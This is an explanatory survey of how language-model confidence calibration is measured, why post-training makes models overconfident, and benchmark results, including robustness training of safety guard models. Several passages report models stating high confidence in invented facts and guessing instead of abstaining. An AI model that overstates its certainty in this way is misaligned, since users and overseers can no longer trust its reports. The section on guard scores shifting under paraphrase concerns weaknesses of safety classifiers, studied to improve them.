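Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 after calibration. Staying close to the average accuracy kept the ECE low, as it does for a constant forecaster. Agreement had twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, which gave it a better Brier score than stated confidence. Agreement also took about ten times as much computation.

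### Scoring the decisions

Proper scores have no obvious units, and an operator can learn little from a Brier score of 0.19 about what would happen if the model started answering questions. Two scores from 2026 are based on the decision to answer or abstain.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same points as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model with confidence s answers at every threshold up to s, so each answer contributes

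s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer scores −0.64 at confidence 0.75, −2.05 at 0.95 and −5.91 at 0.999. The best possible BAS is 1. A model that always reports 0 never answers and scores 0, so a negative BAS means that, averaged over the thresholds, abstaining every time would be better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so BAS is also a proper score.

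On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 had a slightly better ECE than Mistral Medium (0.681 against 0.688) but a much worse BAS (−2.97 against −1.26). The two models were about equally accurate and ranked their answers about equally well. However, Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1, which barely affects ECE but lowers BAS a lot.

BAS also differs from log loss, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. If two models each get one answer right and one wrong, a model that gives both answers a confidence of 0.999 has the same log loss, Brier score and ECE as one that gives both 0.001. Their BAS values are −2.45 and 0.0005, because the second model almost never answers and so does no harm. This distinction may not matter much in practice yet. BAS and log loss were highly correlated across the models and question sets in the benchmark,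 since nearly all the large errors were overconfident.

BAS can depend heavily on the cap placed on confidence, which is needed because ln(0) is infinite. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% loses about 8.2 points. With a cap of 0.99, it would lose 3.6. Language models often write "100%", so BAS values are only comparable if the evaluators used the same cap.

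The other score is EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, introduce it alongside a method for predicting correctness from a model's activations. The user trusts an answer if its confidence is above u, which also represents the level of risk. Trusting a right answer earns 1 − u and rejecting a wrong answer earns u. Trusting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one earns nothing. The total is then divided by what an oracle, which always decides correctly, would earn:

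EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all values of u from 0 to 1, and it always lies between 0 and 1. EURO gives credit for abstaining when the answer was wrong, whereas BAS always gives 0. EURO also penalizes confident errors much less than BAS does. A wrong answer with confidence 0.999 scores only slightly lower than one with confidence 0.95, because the user trusts it at only a few more thresholds.

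Suppose half of a model's answers are right. If the model reports a confidence of 0.5 every time, its ECE is 0 and its AUC-EURO is 0.75. If it reports 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one, its ECE is 0.25 and its AUC-EURO is 0.94. The constant confidence has the better ECE, although the varying confidences lead to perfect decisions at any threshold from 0.25 up to 0.75.

The Brier score would also have settled this case. When exactly half the answers are right, AUC-EURO equals 1 minus the Brier score. Unlike the Brier score, EURO also gives a separate result for each level of risk. Subramani and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on calling software tools, and compared corrections of its token probability with their own predictors. Isotonic regression, a standard correction, had the lowest smooth ECE, 0.021, and an AUC-EURO of 0.795. A predictor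 that used activations from the model's late layers had three times the smooth ECE, 0.063, but a higher AUC-EURO, 0.872. The gap was widest at high risk (u of at least 2/3), where isotonic regression scored 0.688 and the late-layer predictor scored 0.822.

BAS and EURO make the same trade-off at any one threshold but weight the thresholds differently. At a threshold of 0.99, a wrong answer scores 99 points lower than abstaining under BAS, and 0.99 points lower under EURO before normalization. BAS is therefore the better choice if near-certainty is often required, and EURO if moderate thresholds are more typical. Wu and colleagues also describe a version of BAS that has adjustable weights and is still proper.

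For the 100 answers, all four scores that combine calibration and discrimination agree on the order.

| Measure | Raw confidences | Always 0.72 | Corrected confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Brier score (lower) | 0.2045 | 0.2016 | 0.1925 |
| Log loss (lower) | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.571 |
| BAS (higher) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
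| AUC-EURO (higher) | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.787 |

Both decision scores assume that someone applies the threshold to the reported confidence. A model that decides for itself when to abstain may not apply that threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets. The ECE and Brier scores stayed about the same, but the models failed to abstain when the penalty made it worthwhile. A good BAS shows what an operator could achieve by enforcing a threshold, which may be much better than what the model achieves on its own.

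### Confidence that ignores the answer

A forecaster can do well on all of these measures without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a forecaster that reports the chance that the model will get each question right, without looking at the answer. On 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, it had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, all of which look good. Its forecasts are useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but they can't help to choose between answers, because every answer to a question gets the same confidence.

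To detect this in real models, Xia and colleagues propose three measures:

- *Robustness* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the instructions are reworded and the answer keeps its meaning. (Here the term describes the confidence. It says nothing about whether the answer itself stays the same.)
- *Stability* is the same calculation for repeated answers to one prompt that agree in meaning.
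- *Sensitivity* compares the most common answer with the least common one. It measures how much more confidence differs between these two meanings than among answers that share the most common meaning.

The study tested ten methods of obtaining confidence on 11 language models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. It used 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of factual questions in English. To test robustness, it varied the instructions in ten ways (for example, "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question"). To test the other two properties, it used ten random samples per question. GPT-4o judged which answers meant the same thing.

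Most methods scored above 0.9 on robustness and stability, but sensitivity was 0.25 or less on the two question sets below. The methods with the best ECE were among the least sensitive.

| Method | Questions | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on attention (how the model weighs earlier tokens) | SciQ | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Probe that reads only the question | PopQA | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
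| Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | PopQA | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | PopQA | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The probe that reads only the question is a real version of the simulated forecaster. It makes its prediction before the model writes anything, so its sensitivity must be zero. Methods that use the finished answer were more sensitive but often poorly calibrated.

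Sensitivity uses the absolute size of the difference and doesn't check which answer is right, so a method that gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones could also score high. In the simulation, a forecaster that reported 0 or 1 at random, with odds based on difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18. Its poor calibration (an ECE of 0.33) and low stability (0.72) revealed the problem. When the correct answers are known, computing AUROC using only pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question is a more direct test. The forecaster that ignores the answer would score 0.5. Xia and colleagues left out confidence based on agreement among samples, which doesn't fit their design. They consider the traditional measures sufficient when prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

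### Calibrated for the wrong reasons

A model can also match confidence to accuracy by relying on cues that happen to work on the test data. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts. For example, titles such as "President" often appear in world news, and the models sometimes put other stories in that category because of them.

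Bihani and Rayz conclude that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their results support a weaker claim, that a low ECE doesn't rule shortcuts out. On the hate speech task, more than 90% of predictions also relied on shortcuts, even though the ECE was high, between 0.36 and 0.48. They also define shortcuts broadly, counting "awesome" as a shortcut for recognizing a positive review. Still, no measure based only on confidences and outcomes could reveal reliance on shortcuts. That would take test questions on which the shortcut is missing or misleading.

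### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far is confidence from accuracy? | ECE or smooth ECE, with average overconfidence for the direction |
| Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? | AUROC |
| Is the confidence more useful than a constant? | Brier score or log loss, compared with the constant's score on the same answers |
| Would acting on the confidence pay off? | Points at the intended threshold or, if that is unknown, BAS or EURO |
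| Can confidence choose between answers to one question? | AUROC within questions, or sensitivity and stability together |

ECE still belongs in this list because it is easy to interpret. An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average, which is what someone reading "80% sure" needs to know. A Brier score mixes this gap with the difficulty of the questions. Most earlier work also reports ECE, so without it there would be little to compare new results with. ECE also takes little extra work to compute. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), it needs only a confidence and a verdict for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. They checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

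Using ECE alone to choose between methods is risky. A correction that pulls every confidence towards the average will tend to score well, and one that destroys useful information can score best, as in Resin's example. Adding the Brier score guards against both with almost no extra work. AUROC then shows how much of the remaining error can't be fixed by corrections that keep the answers in the same order.

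## Why are language models miscalibrated, and how large is the gap now?

Language models are first trained to predict text, which tends to leave them well calibrated. Developers then train this *base model* further to follow instructions and give the kind of response people prefer. The resulting *post-trained* model, which is what most people use, is often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this difference in detail for semantic confidence (agreement among repeated samples).

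### How predicting text calibrates a model

Base models learn by minimizing *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the actual text. This is log loss, a proper score, applied to whole texts.

Suppose that a model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. A simple adjustment would reduce its loss. On those questions, you multiply the probability of every response that gives the most common answer, in whatever words, by 0.64. You then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. This lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and changes the average loss on these questions by

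−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023

The loss rises a little on the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right (the first term) and falls by more on the other 40% (the second term).

The general form of the adjustment is

new P(response) ∝ P(response) × exp(τ(c)) if the response gives the most common answer, and P(response) otherwise

where c is the semantic confidence for the question and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44. A model is *locally loss-optimal* if no choice of τ would lower its cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

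The theorem doesn't show that real training reaches this point, so Nakkiran and colleagues rely on a conjecture that base models end up with a loss that no easily learned adjustment could lower by much. An earlier theorem partly supports this by showing that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from them. The conjecture is plausible because it doesn't require training to find the best possible model. But it requires the questions to resemble the training data, so it gives no guarantee for TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions.

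How easy the adjustment is to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer in any wording, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do this correctly, it must be able to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates at each point in the response, a small circuit can convert the original token probabilities into the adjusted ones. This shows that the adjustment has a simple form, but not that training will find it, so this link is also partly conjecture.

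Together, these steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't predict which answer is right.

The account may also explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident while base language models aren't. Language model developers stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas classifier developers often continue as long as the number of errors is falling, even if the loss is already rising.

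### What further training and reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers measured calibration error with smooth ECE. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence, or with *chain-of-thought*, writing out their reasoning first.

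Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, which used the probability of a single token, found that larger base models were better calibrated.

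The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. OpenAI had reported a similar contrast in 2023, when the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training made it worse. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one older model, Mistral-7B:

- the base model
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, which continues cross-entropy training on examples of good responses
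- a version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. That fits the theory, since DPO doesn't minimize a proper score, but the result comes from one family of models. According to the theory, nothing in preference training maintains calibration, but the training doesn't have to ruin it.

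Rewarding correct answers has a more predictable effect, which is to make the model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another answer 40% of the time. A single response is then right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the model always gave the first answer, it would be right with probability 0.6 and earn more reward on average. But all its samples would then agree, so its semantic confidence would be 1 even though its chance of being right was only 0.6.

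On both sets of mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when answering immediately became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning first. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration here. Post-trained models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

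Reasoning causes underconfidence because of how semantic confidence works. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and the average confidence is far lower. For someone who uses a single response instead of the most common answer, though, 0.6 is about right, because 60% of the responses are correct.

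Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained those weights to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration error was lower for the models and answer styles where this worked better. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so in principle it could indicate whether a base model is calibrated on questions that nobody has graded.

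### Do tests reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper that proposed penalties for wrong answers, Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers evaluate models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score for answering is therefore the probability of being right, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess.

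This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A model could guess every time and still label its weakest guesses as 5% likely to be right. A test that ignores this label gives developers no reason to make it accurate or to inflate it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) mention in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model may learn to state higher confidence if the people who rate responses during training prefer assured ones, but their study didn't test this.

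### Hard questions and easy questions

The loss-optimality account doesn't cover stated confidence, but most recent figures for commercial models use it.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, after committing to an analysis plan. Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The gap varied a lot with difficulty. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, accuracy was only 58.6% and the models tended to be overconfident. Science questions and reading comprehension were easy for the models, and all except the smallest (Llama 3.1 8B) were underconfident on them. Psychologists have documented the same *hard-easy effect* in people since the 1970s.

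Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also created LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for any guess. For a margin of 1 year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, against 92.0%.

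Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. On a straight line between these two results, confidence and accuracy are equal at about 66%. A test of that difficulty would show no average overconfidence, even though the same models were far too confident about hard guesses. Any single measure of a model's overconfidence therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the test as on the model.

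Michael and colleagues explain overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones as a form of regression to the mean. A model's confidence is a noisy estimate of its chance of being right. Harder questions reduce accuracy directly but affect this estimate less, so it stays closer to its usual level. This explanation doesn't require the wishful thinking that some psychologists have used to explain human overconfidence. Michael and colleagues think regression to the mean is only part of the cause. A model also can't allow for relevant facts it doesn't know if it has no sign that they are missing.

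*Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. When difficulty rose by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points for reasoning models and 7.3 for the others. It rose by 10 for Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Chain-of-thought made calibration worse in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, but those measured agreement among samples rather than stated confidence. The life tables may have been in the training data, so the reasoning models' advantage could be smaller on other tasks.

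### How leading models compare

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The last column below is the Brier score that each would get by always stating its own overall accuracy.

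| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
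| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The two best models had the same Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by twice as much as the other, so its confidence carried more information about which answers were right. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored no better than a constant, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, but one person is too few to represent people in general.

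Newer versions of Claude are generally better calibrated. The Brier score of Opus fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst score of any model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say that the larger model within a generation always scored better, but GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 0.141, slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and Nano (0.133). These differences are within the variation between runs.

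The best models were sometimes underconfident too. On the unknowable questions, they tended to state 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although they were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

More recent models still show large gaps on practical work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models, each from a different company, on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, calculated from Sánchez's results for each confidence band.

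| Model | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | +16 points | +19 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +15 | +21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | +13 | +21 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +5 | +11 |
| Fable 5 | +2 | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 | +2 | +8 |

All six models were overconfident, and all were more overconfident when given the full folder. The evidence was harder to find in the full folder, and confidence fell less than accuracy did, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

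GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only about 82% were right. With only the relevant documents, Fable 5's answers with a confidence of 90 or more averaged 94.5, and 95% were right. But only 65% of the 20 answers it placed between 80 and 89 were right.

On an easier chart-reading test, also by Sánchez, both models got 97.1% right. GPT-5.6-sol again stated about 98% confidence on average, which made it almost perfectly calibrated on this test, while Fable 5 stated 89% and was underconfident. GPT-5.6-sol seems to state about the same confidence however hard the task is.

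The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. With so few questions, each accuracy could easily be off by 7 or 8 points. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. Grading errors can't explain the whole difference between GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, because about half of it comes from their stated confidence, which the grader doesn't affect.

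The largest published gaps are on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 expert-level questions that reports the root-mean-square calibration error of stated confidence. The most accurate model gets 54.8% right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two get 46.5% and 46.4% right, but have errors of 20 and 51 points. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, which is 45 points for the first model and 54 for the other two. Only the second model's error is far below that. The leaderboard gives no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition that gets 46.1% right.

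Some of the improvement on this test comes from higher accuracy. In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. The top model's error has since fallen by 11 points, but the error of an always-certain model with the same accuracy at each date would have fallen by 30 points.

Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are much larger than those on other tests, even for the same model. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces leaderboard results from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 46 points. Its expected calibration error on ConfidenceBench was 0.069, or about 7 points. Part of the reason is that the exam's organizers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance). Even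 a calibrated model will look overconfident if you test it only on questions it got wrong. The effect is probably weaker for newer models, which played no part in the selection.

Errors in the answer key may also contribute. The same article mentions an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident a model will be on everyday questions.

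### Before and after answering

The gap also depends on when you ask a model for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it, then showed them their answer and asked how likely it was to be correct.

| Model | Questions | ECE before answering | ECE after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 |
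| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Answering first made little difference for trivia but usually helped with multi-step problems. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79. Logic was the exception for this model, whose calibration and AUROC both got worse after it wrote out its reasoning. Kale suggests that a long argument can create false certainty. However, the 450-token limit on responses may have cut some solutions short and lowered accuracy, so the errors for mathematics and logic could be smaller in normal use.

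Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. Confidence was highest for answers containing invented facts, averaging 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after, and lowest for answers with faulty reasoning but no invented facts. A confidence threshold would therefore let through many of the fabrications that users most need to catch.

Kale repeated the experiment in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the questions changed the ECE by about 0.05 at most. But on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events, the ECE after answering was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.194 and 0.077 on English trivia. Missing knowledge seems to matter more than the language of the question, although Kale notes that the local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways.

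## Does making a model robust also make it calibrated?

Making a language model robust to rewording sometimes makes its confidence more accurate, but neither robustness nor calibration guarantees the other. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, its confidence or both, even when the right answer stays the same. Developers can train a model to reduce these changes, which makes its outputs more consistent with each other. Whether its confidence is accurate depends on how often its answers are correct, so a consistent model can still be overconfident.

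A model that states 95% confidence however a question is worded, but is right 80% of the time, is stable and overconfident by 15 points. It would score perfectly on Xia and colleagues' robustness measure, which measures only whether confidence stays the same. GPT-5.6-sol came close to behaving this way in Sánchez's tests, where its stated confidence hardly changed between easy and hard tasks.

A model can also be calibrated without being robust. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded in two ways. It gives the same answer to both versions of a question, but its confidence depends on the wording.

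| Questions | Confidence, first wording | Confidence, second wording | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |

With the first wording, the model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.4, and 20 of them are right. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated with the first wording, and it is with the second too. Yet changing the wording moves the confidence by 0.4 on half the questions, because those questions fall into different confidence groups under the two wordings.

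You can also change a model's calibration without changing how robust its answers are. If a model chooses between two options, doubling its log-odds turns a confidence of 0.75 into 0.90 but never changes which option it prefers, so its answers are as stable as before.

### Training guard models to ignore wording

So a model can in principle be robust without being calibrated, or calibrated without being robust, but training for one might still tend to improve the other. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on *guard models*, which judge whether another model's response is safe, using two sizes each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each guard gives the probability that a response is safe, and rewording the response can change that probability a lot. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe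 conversations" only 0.41.

To reduce this sensitivity, the researchers had a small language model paraphrase each response and discard any version that it judged to have a different meaning. The guard scored all the remaining versions, and these scores determined one target for the whole set. Further training then moved each version's score towards the target by minimizing

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − target|

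where pᵢ is the score of version i and n is the number of versions. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the response is really safe. If a guard gives every version 0.95, the target is 0.95 and the loss is zero, however often the guard is wrong.

The target was usually the 40th percentile of the scores, but it was the 25th if a few versions scored much higher than the rest and the 75th if a few scored much lower.

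Pinneri and Louizos then measured ECE on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. They also tried *temperature scaling*, a correction applied after training that divides every log-odds by one number, T, fitted on labelled examples. Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1.

| Guard model | ECE before training | With temperature scaling only | With robustness training only | With both |
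|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 (T = 5.0) | 0.186 | 0.120 (T = 2.8) |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 (T = 5.0) | 0.182 | 0.118 (T = 3.2) |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 (T = 1.13) | 0.090 | 0.073 (T = 0.75) |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 (T = 0.96) | 0.130 | 0.045 (T = 0.57) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 (T = 5.0) | 0.428 | 0.220 (T = 5.0) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 (T = 5.0) | 0.444 | 0.237 (T = 5.0) |

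Robustness training clearly improved LLaMA Guard's calibration, made Granite Guardian's worse and left ShieldGemma with most of its error. The fitted temperatures suggest why. They fell after training for both sizes of LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian, which means that training had lowered the guards' confidence relative to their accuracy. This helped LLaMA Guard, which had been very overconfident. Granite Guardian's confidence had been about right, so it became underconfident, and the best correction was to raise its confidence again. Its fitted temperature of 0.57 raises a score of 0.75 to 0.87.

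A temperature fitted before robustness training therefore won't suit the model afterwards. Keeping the larger Granite Guardian's old temperature of 0.96 would have corrected almost none of its miscalibration.

Part of the improvement in LLaMA Guard came from better judgments. The larger version's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.6%, and its ECE fell by 7 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, the accuracy gain would account for about 2 of those points and lower confidence for the rest.

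ShieldGemma was harder to correct because no temperature T could have calibrated it. It was right on less than half of the responses, but its confidence in the preferred of two labels can't fall below 0.5. The fitting procedure also capped T at 5, and both versions of ShieldGemma reached the cap before and after training. The original LLaMA Guard models reached it too, so temperature scaling alone might have done better with a higher cap.

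Even with the cap, temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than robustness training alone for all six guards, although the difference was tiny for LLaMA Guard. Robustness training needs no labelled examples and can improve accuracy, but it isn't a good substitute for temperature scaling if labels are available and the aim is calibration.

The paper's summary is more favorable than its results. It says that robustness training improved calibration by up to 40%, but the largest reduction in ECE was 35%, for the smaller LLaMA Guard. It describes Granite Guardian's calibration as maintained, although ECE rose by half for the larger version and nearly doubled for the smaller one. It also says that combining the two methods consistently gave the best calibration, but the smaller Granite Guardian was best calibrated without either method.

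The choice of target also mattered more for calibration than consistency did. Pinneri and Louizos repeated the training with the mean and the median of the scores as targets. Averaged over the six guards, ECE was 0.273 before training. It stayed at 0.273 with the mean target, rose to 0.287 with the median and fell to 0.242 with the percentile targets. Yet the mean target made the guards more consistent than the percentile targets did on borderline responses, those with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. With the mean target, at least one paraphrase changed the label for 14% of these responses in the larger guards and 3% in the smaller ones, compared with 29% and 32% with the percentile targets. Some of this consistency was trivial, because the mean target pushed the guards towards calling everything safe.

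The paraphrases were another weakness. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model that filtered them, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the model accepted, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Among those it accepted with at least 95% confidence, the share was 83%. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorized people in. A guard that learns to score such pairs alike may lose a distinction it needs.

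### Why temperature scaling can't stop label flips

Pinneri and Louizos describe the relationship between calibration and consistency as running in both directions, because temperature scaling sometimes reduced the rate of label flips. Their appendix shows how limited this effect is. Suppose a guard labels a response safe when its score p is at least 0.5. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and dividing by a positive T can't change whether a number is above or below 0:

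p ≥ 0.5 ⇔ log-odds(p) ≥ 0 ⇔ log-odds(p)/T ≥ 0 ⇔ scaled p ≥ 0.5

Every label therefore stays the same, and so does every disagreement between paraphrases. With T = 5, the scores of 0.98 and 0.41 in the example above become 0.69 and 0.48. The gap is much smaller, but the guard still labels one refusal safe and the other unsafe. The measured flip rates at this threshold were identical with and without temperature scaling for all six guards.

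The apparent improvement comes from counting flips within confidence bands. For the larger ShieldGemma, temperature scaling lowered the flip rate for scores between 0.25 and 0.75 from 50% to 3% without changing any labels. Scaling moved many stable responses from the high-confidence band into this one, so unstable responses made up a smaller share of it.

At other thresholds, temperature scaling can change the number of flips, but only in the way that moving the threshold would. With T = 5, for example, requiring a scaled score of 0.6 gives the same labels as requiring an original score of 0.88.

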